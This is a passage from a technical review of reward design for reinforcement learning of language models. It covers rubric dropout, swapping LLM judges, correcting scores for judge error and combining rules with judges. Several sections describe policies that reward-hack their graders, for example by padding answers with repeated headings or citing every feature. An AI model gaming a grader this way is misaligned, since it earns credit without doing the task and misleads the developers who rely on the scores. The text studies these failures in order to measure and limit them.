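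The experiment also qualifies Mahmoud and colleagues' encouraging result with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. The exploitation rate in that run stayed flat for roughly 475 steps, but Liu and colleagues' policies found their strategy only several hundred steps beyond that point. Steps in the two experiments aren't equivalent, and a refusal would fail most criteria that require particular facts. Still, a flat rate over a limited run doesn't show that longer training would be safe. Both judges that the Llama policies fooled date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

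### Changing the criteria during training

A rubric normally stays the same throughout training, and many criteria, such as a requirement to be well organised, recur across questions in almost the same words. A policy that finds a shortcut for satisfying such a criterion earns the credit whenever the criterion appears. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make these shortcuts less reliable by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step and applying the usual reward formula to the remaining criteria.

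The judge grades all the answers in a GRPO group on the same reduced rubric, since scores based on different criteria would not be comparable. The method draws a new selection of criteria at each training step, always keeps at least three, and needs no extra calls to the judge.

Suppose one answer leads its group because it meets a single criterion with a weight of 10, and another has the same lead from ten criteria with a weight of 1 each. If training drops half of the criteria, the first answer loses its whole lead half of the time, while the second usually keeps about half of its lead. Averaged over many steps, both leads shrink by the same factor, and GRPO largely undoes this shrinkage when it divides by the standard deviation. But the reward for the single criterion is much noisier. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion, though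 they offer the idea only as an intuition.

GPT-4o-mini served as the training judge for Qwen3 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the reference judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded answers to questions from two outside benchmarks, ResearchQA and the hard part of HealthBench. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's reference score in medicine peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its GPT-4o-mini score rose to 72%. In science, the reference score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. By then the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

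The table gives the reference judge's scores. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600, after reward hacking had set in.

| Policy and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
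| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. For the 8-billion-parameter science policy, it also reduced the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted but the reference judge rejected, from 37.3% to 29.5%. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria left the policy slightly worse than no dropout did, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to represent a good answer.

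The medical gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Nearly every setting was run only once, but Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout. One run scored 26.2, and the other scored 23.1, which is almost the same as the score without dropout. Two runs with identical settings therefore differed by as much as the biggest medical gain in the table. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are more convincing because they are larger and appear at both dropout rates.

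Dropout also slows the decline without stopping it. With half of the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter science policy peaked at 69.8% but still finished near 53%. The best checkpoint from the ordinary run scored 67.5%. If a reference judge were available to find that checkpoint, stopping early would have helped far more than dropout in this experiment, and the two can be combined.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria state the same requirement and training drops each with a probability of 50%, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, so a shared requirement disappears half of the time. In their main comparison, this raised the late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain was for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, but in the other pair of runs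 with that policy, dropping whole groups did about a point worse.

Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, a simplified version of POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. It finished 1.2 points below the ordinary run in medicine. Such criteria carry the most information about which answer is better, but they may also be the ones the policy is learning to exploit. Because the method was simplified, the result may not apply to the original POW3R.

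Dropping criteria from a rubric can't add ones that are missing. If the full rubric doesn't penalise padding or false claims, a random half of it won't either. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training, as a complement to dropout.

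## What changes when the judge is replaced

Researchers who rank systems with an LLM judge often assume that a different judge would change the scores but keep the order. Several benchmarks published in 2026 include a test of this assumption, in which another judge grades the same outputs. The assumption holds fairly well for systems that are far apart, but it is less reliable for close rivals and can fail when researchers measure how much a system improved.

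### Four benchmarks with a change of judge

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on 842 professional tasks, with and without a skill (a set of expert instructions for that kind of work). GPT-5.5 graded each attempt against a checklist. For 50 of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 then regraded the attempts by three of the models.

In *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) also use checklists to score research tasks taken from real projects. They compared three judges on seven models and 20 of their 75 tasks. Both benchmarks report a loose score, the average share of criteria that an attempt meets, and a strict score, the share of attempts that meet every criterion.

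*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drew office tasks from a start-up's records and tested 32 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model use files and tools. A judge read some of the finished work as text and viewed the rest, such as slides and web pages, as images.

The judge has less influence in the compiler benchmark *MLIRBench* (Maganti, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Nine models read pairs of programs, predicted each program's output, and decided whether the two would behave alike. A deterministic check of that decision supplies a third of the score, and a judge grades most of the rest.

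| Study | Judges | Systems | Change in scores | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | Sonnet 5.5 lower by 1.3 to 10.8 points (loose) and 6 to 22 points (strict) | Same order on all six scores |
| Lin and colleagues | GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash | 7 | Qwen accepts 88.0% of criteria, DeepSeek 82.1% | Rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 (loose) |
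| Maganti and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9 | GPT-4.1 higher by 1.2 to 6.7 points | One pair of neighbours swaps (rank correlation 0.98) |
| Zhong and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 32 | Stronger judges generally score lower | Correlations over single outputs of 0.92 (text) and 0.87 (images) |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two judges put the systems in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

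Replacing the judge rarely changes every system's score by the same amount. In Maganti and colleagues' test, the score from GPT-4.1 was 1.2 points higher than the score from GPT-5.4 Mini for Llama 4 and 6.7 points higher for Kimi K2.6, so subtracting a fixed number from the scores GPT-4.1 gave wouldn't turn them into GPT-5.4 Mini's. Because the judge determines only two thirds of the score, a 6.7-point difference overall means a difference of about 10 points on that part.

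Strict scores exaggerate differences between judges. Suppose a task has eight independent criteria and a judge passes each 90% of the time. An attempt passes all eight 43% of the time. If a stricter judge passes each criterion 85% of the time, that figure drops to 27%, so a 5-point difference per criterion becomes a 16-point difference per task. Real criteria aren't independent, but the same thing happened in Li and colleagues' test, where Sonnet 5.5 lowered loose scores by 6.7 points on average and strict scores by 15.1.

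Lin and colleagues also compared DeepSeek and Qwen criterion by criterion. The two judges agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 verdicts. In 648 of the 715 disagreements, Qwen accepted what DeepSeek rejected. If DeepSeek was right every time, Qwen accepted 37% of unmet criteria and rejected fewer than 1% of met ones. If Qwen was right every time, DeepSeek rejected about 7% of met criteria and accepted about 6% of unmet ones. The verdicts fit both readings, and telling them apart would require independent labels, which Lin and colleagues name as their next step.

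### What a rank correlation can hide

Replacing the judge can reverse the order of two systems if their scores shift by different amounts and the difference exceeds the original gap between them. With GPT-5.5 as judge, Claude Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 5.3 points on loose completion scores without a skill. Sonnet 5.5 scored Opus 10.5 points lower and GLM 7.3 points lower, which cut the lead to 2.1. If Opus had led by only 3 points under GPT-5.5, the same shifts would have put GLM ahead.

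On Li and colleagues' full leaderboard, six of the seven gaps between neighbouring models are under 3 points for loose completion with a skill. When Sonnet 5.5 regraded three of the models, their scores on this measure changed by amounts that differed by up to 4 points. The unchanged order of those three is therefore weak evidence about the order of all eight. Even among the three, Sonnet 5.5 put Opus only 2 points ahead of GLM on each strict score, a difference of one task out of 50.

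When systems' scores are far apart, a high rank correlation between the old and new judges mostly reflects the spacing. If five systems score 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, a new judge can move each score by up to 7 points in either direction and the rank correlation will still be 1. The same judge could put three systems that score 62, 63 and 64 in any order, so the perfect correlation among the first five is little help in choosing between these three.

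The number of systems also changes what a correlation means. Swapping one pair of neighbours lowers Spearman's rank correlation from 1 to 0.5 with three systems and to 0.964 with seven, but leaves it above 0.999 with 32. Swapping two separate pairs among seven systems lowers it to 0.929. Lin and colleagues report values of 0.964 and 0.929 for seven models, so each pair of their judges disagreed about the order of one or two neighbouring pairs. GPT-6.1-Sol came first with all three judges, but the correlation would be the same if one of the swaps had changed the winner.

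How much judges agree can depend on the measure. In Lin and colleagues' paper, the average correlation between judges was 0.952 for loose scores and 0.903 for strict ones. They plotted the loose ranks because agreement was higher, but their main results use the strict score. The lower correlation is the relevant one for readers who care about complete success.

Some changes in ranking have nothing to do with the new judge. In Maganti and colleagues' test, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 swapped ranks when GPT-4.1 became the judge, but they had been only 0.4 points apart, and GLM's score moved by more than a point when GPT-5.4 Mini graded the same answers again. Those repeats also reversed the order of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini. The choice of questions also affected the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second and GPT-OSS 120B third on the full benchmark of 1,768 pairs of programs, but on the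 100 pairs in the judge test, GPT-OSS came second with every judge and in every repeat.

A comparison of judges needs a baseline for how much scores and ranks move when the same judge grades the same outputs twice. Without it, a researcher may mistake ordinary noise for an effect of the new judge. GPT-5.4 Mini's repeats all stayed within 1.15 points of its original scores, but such low noise does not rule out a large change when another judge replaces it.

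Zhong and colleagues' correlations are harder to interpret because they compare the scores of individual outputs rather than the average scores of the 32 systems. Such a correlation can be high because both judges score easy tasks high and hard ones low, even if they disagree about which system did better on each task. Zhong and colleagues also compare the rankings, and report that strong systems stay near the top and weak ones near the bottom. The order changes most in the middle, and more for images than for text.

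### The same order but a different gain

Li and colleagues wanted to know how much a skill helps an agent, which depends on the difference between two scores for the same model. The table gives their loose completion scores for the 50 regraded tasks.

| Model | GPT-5.5: without skill | With skill | Gain | Sonnet 5.5: without skill | With skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78.4 | 82.2 | 3.8 | 67.9 | 78.0 | 10.1 |
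| GLM-5.2 | 73.1 | 79.0 | 5.9 | 65.8 | 73.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.5 | 74.4 | 2.9 | 60.7 | 66.2 | 5.5 |

Both judges ranked the models in the same order, with and without a skill, but they disagreed about how much the skill helped. With GPT-5.5 as judge, GLM gained the most from the skill and Opus gained 3.8 points. With Sonnet 5.5 as judge, Opus gained the most, at 10.1 points. Someone deciding whether to write skills for Opus would estimate their benefit differently depending on the judge, and comparing the judges' rankings would not reveal the difference.

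A stricter judge leaves the measured gain from a skill unchanged only if it lowers the scores with and without the skill equally. Sonnet 5.5 lowered Opus's score by 10.5 points without the skill and by 4.2 with it. It also lowered the other two models' scores more when they had no skill. This may be because the checklists draw on the skills. An agent without the skill may often come close to meeting a criterion, and a judge that rejects near misses would then lower its score more.

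Under strict completion scoring with GPT-5.5 as the judge, the skill raised the share of fully completed tasks by 24 points for Opus, 16 for GLM and 4 for Gemini. With Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the gains were 18, 18 and 6. Li and colleagues' main conclusion, that stronger models turn skills into many more fully completed tasks, holds with both judges, at least for these three models. Opus benefits more than GLM only when GPT-5.5 is the judge.

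These gains come from only 50 tasks and have no published confidence intervals, so part of the disagreement may be noise. When GPT-5.5 graded Opus's attempts a second time, the three strict scores moved by 2, 4 and 6 points. These shifts are much smaller than the 16 to 22 point gaps between Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 on the same scores, but they are large enough to matter when two gains differ by 8 points.

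Human labels help to decide between the judges here. People graded Opus's attempts too, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 96% of 941 individual decisions.

| Strict score for Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5, two runs | People | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion without skill | 28 and 30 | 28 | 12 |
| Completion with skill | 52 and 56 | 54 | 30 |
| Process with skill | 26 and 20 | 20 | 8 |

By this standard, Sonnet 5.5 was much too strict with Opus. The labels cover only Opus, so we can't tell from them whether Sonnet 5.5 was equally strict with GLM and Gemini. A preference for its own family probably doesn't explain its scores, because on five of the six it took at least as much off Opus, another Anthropic model, as off GLM.

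The comparison changed more than the judging model. GPT-5.5 ran inside OpenAI's Codex and Sonnet 5.5 inside Anthropic's Claude Code, and these programs may search an agent's files for evidence differently. GPT-5.5 had also helped write the tasks and checklists, which may have made it better at applying them as intended.

### Replacing a rule with a judge

Switching from a deterministic check to a judge can move scores even more. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o regrade benchmark answers that a rule had graded. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems, the base model's score rose from 25.7 to 39.0. Two models that had been nearly tied swapped ranks.

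If GPT-4o was right every time and the rule accepted no wrong answers, the rule rejected about a third of the base model's correct answers. In Huang and colleagues' other test, the common checkers rejected far fewer correct answers, 7 to 14% on average. GPT-4o may have accepted some wrong answers, in which case the true score lies between the rule's score and GPT-4o's.

The difference matters most when researchers compare a model before and after training. Suppose training raises this base model's score under the rule by 13.3 points, to 39.0. If GPT-4o's grades were right, the base model already solved 39% of the problems, and training may only have taught it to write its answers in a form that the rule can parse. Whether training appeared to help would then depend on how the program extracts and compares answers.

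Learning to write a readable answer can be useful, for example if other software has to process it, but it isn't an improvement in mathematics. Using both the rule and the judge to grade answers from before and after training separates the two effects. If the gain is large with the rule and close to zero with the judge, most of it probably comes from formatting.

Near ties are vulnerable for the same reason. If two models are equally good, but one writes fractions that the checker can parse and the other writes decimals that it can't, the first will score higher.

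### When scores reveal the true order

A developer can sometimes be sure that a judge has ranked two systems correctly without knowing the judge's error rates. According to the score formula, a judge that only accepts or rejects outputs will put the more accurate system first, given enough outputs, if the judge's false negative rate *a* and false positive rate *b* are the same for both systems and add up to less than 1. The developer still can't tell how accurate either system is or how large the true difference is.

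This no longer holds when the judge can choose from three or more possible marks. Suppose an answer can be bad, fair or good, worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and the judge marks two systems as follows.

| | Bad | Fair | Good | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, marks from the judge | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1.00 |
| B, marks from the judge | 10% | 54% | 36% | 1.26 |

If the judge is always right, B is better. But suppose it marks 40% of fair answers as good and makes no other mistakes. A's marks would still be correct, since A has no fair answers. B's marks of 10% bad, 54% fair and 36% good would come from answers that were actually 10% bad and 90% fair, since 40% of 90% is 36%. B's true average would be 0.90, and A would be better.

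Both explanations predict exactly the same marks, so grading more outputs wouldn't help the developer choose between them. The judge in the second explanation is also reasonable, because it gives every kind of answer its correct mark more often than any other mark. The developer needs information from outside the scores. In this example, having people check a sample of B's "good" answers would be enough.

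The order of A and B depends on how generously the judge scores mediocre answers, because A's answers are either very good or very bad and B's are nearly always mediocre. If A had at least as large a share of answers as B at or above every quality level, any judge that gives better answers higher marks on average would rank A first. This is another reason why rankings of widely separated systems tend to stay the same when the judge changes.

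Splitting a grade into yes-or-no criteria doesn't restore the guarantee. Suppose a judge grades two criteria, and its only error is to pass half of the answers that fail the second. System A always meets the first criterion and never meets the second, for a true average of 50%. System B meets the first 50% of the time and the second 60% of the time, for a true average of 55%. The judge gives A 75% and B 65%. It ranks the systems correctly on each criterion but not on the average, because A fails the second criterion more often and so gains more from the judge's error.

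### Stable rankings from poor verdicts

Averaging over many outputs reduces the effect of random errors, but it can also make a poor judge look reliable. Suppose a judge correctly grades only 55% of correct outputs and 55% of incorrect ones. It gives a system with 70% accuracy a score of 52%, and one with 40% accuracy a score of 49%. With 10,000 outputs from each system, the 3-point difference is more than four times its standard error, so repeated tests will almost always rank the two systems in the same order.

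Suppose another judge ignores correctness and accepts 52% of outputs written in one system's style and 49% of those written in the other's. Its scores are the same as the first judge's and just as stable, but its ranking contains no information about accuracy and would reverse if the two systems swapped writing styles.

Two judges' average scores can agree closely even when many individual verdicts are bad. Maganti and colleagues make this point about their own results. Of GPT-4.1's 738 judgments of programs that ran successfully, 111 (15%) had internally inconsistent parts, yet it ranked the models almost exactly as GPT-5.4 Mini did. The rankings were also closer because a third of the score was deterministic and therefore the same with both judges. A fairer test of the judges would leave that part out. Both judges come from OpenAI, so they may also share errors that a judge from another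 company wouldn't make.

Judges can also agree with each other while disagreeing with people. Zhong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between Sonnet 4.6's and GPT-5.4's scores for office work graded as images. They also had people score 48 outputs, half of them graded as text and half as images.

| How the judge saw the work | Average human score | Average Sonnet 4.6 score | Rank correlation with people |
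|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.476 | 0.504 | 0.790 |
| Images | 0.666 | 0.492 | −0.259 |

On the images, Sonnet 4.6 gave lower scores than people did, and it tended to give its higher scores to the outputs people liked less. With only 24 outputs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.2, so the negative sign may be due to chance. But even the top of that range is far below the agreement between the two judges. A second judge that looks at the same rendered pages may miss the same problems, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

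Looking at individual outputs gives a better idea of a judge's quality than repeating the ranking. Unlike a rank correlation, Lin and colleagues' table of 9,874 paired verdicts shows which way two judges disagree, and Li and colleagues' human labels show which of two judges people side with.

### Recovering the true accuracy

If a developer knows a judge's error rates, rearranging the score formula gives an estimate of the true accuracy from the measured score *m*:

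$$\hat{p} = \frac{m - b}{1 - a - b}$$

Epidemiologists use the same calculation, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Cai and colleagues' backward correction applies the formula to individual rewards.

Suppose a judge accepts 620 of 1,000 outputs, so *m* is 0.62. In a separate sample, people label 100 outputs correct and 100 wrong. The judge rejects 5 of the correct ones and accepts 15 of the wrong ones, so *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.15. The estimated share of correct outputs among the 1,000 is (0.62 − 0.15) / 0.80, or 58.8%.

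This estimate has three sources of sampling error, because *m*, *a* and *b* all come from samples. If *n* is the number of graded outputs, and the labelled sample contains *n*₁ correct and *n*₀ wrong outputs, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{1}{1-a-b}\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \frac{\hat{p}^2\, a(1-a)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\hat{p})^2\, b(1-b)}{n_0}}$$

In the example this is 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 53% to 65%. The uncorrected score has a narrower range, 62% plus or minus 3 points, only because that range ignores the judge's errors. The next table shows how the interval changes with more data, assuming the rates stay the same and half of the labelled outputs are correct.

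| Outputs graded by the judge | Outputs labelled by people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | ± 6.1 points |
| 100,000 | 200 | ± 4.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | ± 4.3 points |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | ± 2.2 points |

Having the judge grade a hundred times as many outputs narrows the interval less than having people label 800 more. Grading more outputs with a judge is cheap, but beyond a certain point the small labelled sample limits the precision.

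Comparing two systems takes fewer labels if the judge has the same error rates for both. If the other system scores 58% with the same judge, the estimated difference in accuracy is 0.04 / 0.80, or 5 points. An error in *b* shifts both estimates in the same direction, so it mostly cancels out. Uncertainty in the error rates adds only about a quarter of a point to the standard error of the difference, and nearly all the rest comes from the limited number of graded outputs.

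But if the judge accepts 25% of the other system's wrong outputs instead of 15%, that system's true accuracy is (0.58 − 0.25) / 0.70, or about 47%. The real gap is then almost 12 points, and using one pair of error rates for both systems would hide more than half of it. Labeling outputs from each system is therefore safer, at least until the rates turn out to be similar.

The correction also fails if a policy has learned to trigger the judge's errors after people labelled the outputs. If its score rises to 90%, the formula with the old error rates gives an accuracy of 94%, even if most of the answers are now wrong. Only labels for the new outputs can reveal this. If a score falls below *b*, the formula gives a negative accuracy. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but a clearly negative result means the error rates don't fit the outputs.

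Even a successful correction estimates only the average. It doesn't show which outputs the judge marked incorrectly, and it can't correct a strict score unless the developer measures error rates for whole checklists. A small error rate on each criterion may add up to a large one over ten criteria.

### Thresholds, comparisons over time and reporting

The meaning of a threshold depends on the judge. If a company deploys an agent only when it fully completes at least half of its tasks, Opus 4.8 passes with GPT-5.5 as the judge (52%) but falls well short with Sonnet 5.5 (30%) on the same attempts. A stable ranking doesn't solve this problem, because the best of three agents may still not be good enough to deploy.

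A developer who changes judges can convert an old threshold if both judges have graded the same outputs, as in Lin and colleagues' paired verdicts. If DeepSeek's verdicts are treated as the standard, Qwen has a false negative rate of 0.8% and a false positive rate of 36.7%. The correction formula then converts a Qwen score of 90% to a DeepSeek score of about 85%, and 80% to about 69%. The gap grows from 5 points to 11 because a lower score means there are more unmet criteria for Qwen to accept. The conversion assumes that Qwen's error rates are the same for every model, which the pooled verdicts can't confirm.

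It makes sense to set a threshold on the estimated accuracy and allow for its uncertainty. In the earlier example, the estimate was 58.8%, with an interval from 53% to 65%. The raw score of 62% would meet a 60% threshold. The corrected estimate falls just short, but its interval extends to both sides of 60%, so the developer needs more labels to decide.

Comparisons over time have the same problem when the judge changes between measurements. The same GLM 5.1 answers scored 49.8 with GPT-5.4 Mini as judge and 55.9 with GPT-4.1. If a developer had used GPT-5.4 Mini to judge last year's model and GPT-4.1 to judge this year's, a 6-point rise could mean no progress. Zhong and colleagues therefore advise against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard.

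A developer who replaces the judge can separate the effect of the change from real progress by storing the old system's outputs and having the new judge grade them too. The difference between the old and new judges' scores on those outputs measures the effect of the judge, and the difference between the old and new systems' scores under the new judge measures progress. A developer who kept only the old scores can't separate the two. A company may also update a hosted judge without changing its name. Regrading a small, fixed set of labelled outputs at regular intervals would reveal such a change, as well as any drift from new grading software or an edited prompt.

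Researchers who publish a score should report everything that could have changed the verdicts. For an LLM judge, that includes its exact version, its prompt and reasoning settings, the software it ran in, and how the parser treated missing verdicts. For a deterministic check, it includes the library and its configuration, since the two Math-Verify configurations that Xin tested disagreed on about half of the rewritten answers. The raw score and error rates are also worth reporting next to any corrected figure, so that others can repeat the correction with better labels.

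Along with the correlation, researchers who test a second judge should report each system's score from both judges, which shows how close the systems were and how far each one moved. They should also count the disagreements in each direction to show which judge is more lenient, and repeat the grading with the original judge to show how much of the movement is noise. If they conclude that a change improved a system, the second judge has to grade the outputs from both before and after the change.

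## Choosing deterministic checks, judges or a combination

A deterministic check is usually the better reward when success leaves evidence a program can inspect, such as a changed database row or code that runs. Agents that operate software through its screens often leave such evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions web addresses, form contents and database changes, but warns that these signals are incomplete when the goal is ambiguous or depends on a user's preferences or on safety.

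Deterministic checks also work better when a developer can list the correct outputs or convert them to one standard form. Whole numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy to compare. Sets, intervals and long algebraic expressions are harder, and a matcher that handles them badly will reject correct answers to some of the hardest questions. Sometimes it is easier to change the task than the matcher, for example by asking for a duration in minutes.

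The case for a deterministic check gets stronger as training gets longer, because a judge that works well in a run of 200 steps may fail in a run of 2,000. DeepSeek limited this risk by using preference rewards only late in DeepSeek-R1's training.

A judge is the better choice when valid answers vary too widely to list, as with a cover letter, or when a program could measure only a poor stand-in for quality. A program can count a letter's words and search for the employer's name, but a useless letter could satisfy both checks. Because the checks are deterministic, that letter would pass every time, and a policy could learn to exploit this during training.

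### Seven imperfect graders and an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of grader on a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. In the task, rules allow or block an AI agent's requests based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all and work out which features decided a given case. The policy sees the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

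The true score rewards an explanation for citing the features that mattered and no others. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that mattered) and recall (the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation cites). If three features decided the case and the explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1 and its true score is 0.55.

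The team then built seven kinds of imperfect grader:

- The outcome check looks only for the right decision word, "allowed" or "blocked".
- The sufficiency check asks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, and ignores irrelevant ones.
- The recall check also ignores irrelevant features.
- The noisy check randomly changes which features it counts as cited.
- The outdated check works from a version of the rules with one rule missing.
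- The coarse check can't tell similar features apart.
- In the last grader, a Claude Haiku model reads the explanation and lists the features it cites, and a program computes the score from that list.

Each grader supplied the reward for training Qwen3-4B over 150 steps, with groups of eight answers. Before training, the model's true score on 96 new cases was 0.731. In the table, the selection error is the probability that a grader scores the worse of two test explanations higher, with a tie counted as half an error. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

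| Reward | Selection error | True score after training | Steps without an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Outdated check | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |
| Coarse check | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outcome check | 0.453 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Recall check | 0.193 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Noisy check, 15% of features changed | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
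| Sufficiency check | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

The best and worst policies both came from deterministic rewards. With the sufficiency check, the policy learned to cite nearly everything, and it finished below its starting score even though its reward was almost perfect. The outcome check gave nearly every answer full marks, so most groups produced no update. This is partly because the prompt already contained the decision and the policy only had to repeat it. An outcome check on a mathematics problem is much harder to satisfy.

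The policy trained with the LLM judge did as well as those trained on the exact score. However, the judge only extracted a list of features, and a program computed the score from that list. The result therefore supports using a model to read free text and a program to score what the model extracts. It provides little evidence about judges that give an overall verdict, and it comes from one short run with a small policy.

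The run with the judge took 16.2 hours, compared with about 75 minutes for the others. It made 1,496 calls to the judge, which works out at 39 seconds per call, so making more calls in parallel would probably have removed much of the delay.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that selection error and the direction of a grader's errors helped predict the damage. When the same amount of misranking reached the policy, graders that overrated answers did 2.3 times as much damage as graders that underrated them. They therefore advise developers to lean towards strict grading. The total damage supports this advice less strongly, because the noisy check underrated answers on average but still did about as much damage as the sufficiency check.

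In ten further runs with new software and two models, the sufficiency check always led to a lower true score than exact rewards did, by 0.017 to 0.096. The gap was more than twice its standard error in seven of these runs. The average gap in the original experiment was 0.218, and the team couldn't explain why it was larger. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

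### How combined graders err

Suppose a rule rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, while a judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, a developer can calculate the error rates of the rule and judge combined by multiplying probabilities.

A design that accepts an answer if either grader accepts it will reject a correct answer only when both reject it, which happens 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.7% of the time. Both graders reject a wrong answer 0.99 × 0.80 = 79.2% of the time, so this design's false positive rate is 20.8%. A design that requires both graders to accept has a false positive rate of 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2%. It accepts 0.86 × 0.95 = 81.7% of correct answers, so its false negative rate is 18.3%.

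The fourth column of the table assumes a hard set of questions on which the policy is right 10% of the time. The last column shows what happens once the policy gives all its wrong answers in a form the judge always accepts.

| Design | False negatives | False positives | Accepted answers that are correct | False positives after the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 14% | 1% | 91% | 1% |
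| Judge alone | 5% | 20% | 35% | 100% |
| Either accepts | 0.7% | 20.8% | 35% | 100% |
| Both accept | 18.3% | 0.2% | 98% | 1% |

Once the policy finds the exploit, the "either" design accepts every wrong answer. Huang and colleagues used this design in their runs, where a judge rechecked the answers that a rule had rejected. The "both" design can't accept more wrong answers than the rule does, so if the judge fails, the design loses only the extra protection the judge provided. It still fails if the policy finds a wrong answer that both graders accept.

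The rule alone separates correct answers from wrong ones better than the two combinations do. Its acceptance rate is 85 percentage points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, compared with 78.5 points for the "either" design and 81.5 for the "both" design. A second grader is therefore worth adding only to solve a specific problem, such as correct answers that the rule can't parse or wrong ones that it accepts.

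The two graders' errors are probably not independent, since an unusual answer can cause both to err. In Huang and colleagues' tests, an untuned judge accepted only about half of the correct answers that the rule had rejected. At that rate, the "either" design would reject about 7% of correct answers instead of 0.7%. Regardless of how the errors are related, the false positive rate must be between 20% and 21% for the "either" design and between 0% and 1% for the "both" design. Assuming independence therefore affects the estimate of how many correct answers a judge recovers much more than the estimate of how many wrong answers it accepts.

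The designs also differ in how many judge calls they need. If the rule runs first, the "either" design needs the judge only for answers that the rule rejects, and the "both" design only for those it accepts. On the hard questions, the rule accepts 9.5% of all answers. The "either" design would send the other 90.5% to the judge, almost ten times as many as the "both" design.

### A rule with graded rewards inside it

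A rule gives no signal when it accepts or rejects every answer in a group. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, address this with a method called HERO, in which a rule decides whether an answer gets a high or a low reward and a learned reward model makes small distinctions within each level. (The reward model gives a number and doesn't write a verdict, so it isn't an LLM judge in the usual sense.)

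The method divides the answers in a group into those the rule accepts and those it rejects. Within each part, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If *x* is an answer's rescaled score, its reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha x & \text{if the rule rejects it} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta x & \text{if the rule accepts it} \end{cases}$$

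When α and β are both 0.05, rejected answers get a reward between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers get one between 0.95 and 1.05. A correct answer that the rule wrongly rejects can get more reward than other rejected answers, but always less than an accepted one.

On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, the rule used in training recognised 68% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. At its most lenient setting, the reward model recognised 92% of the correct answers and accepted 46% of the wrong ones. At its strictest, it recognised 62% of the correct answers and accepted 18% of the wrong ones.

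Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 easy-to-check problems, 2,000 hard-to-check problems, or 1,000 of each. The table gives average accuracy on four easy-to-check tests and on two hard-to-check ones, which GPT-4o graded. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1 on the hard-to-check ones.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Rule alone | HERO |
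|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 and 54.6 | 58.3 and 57.1 | 62.0 and 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 and 53.7 | 47.4 and 54.2 | 56.8 and 56.5 |
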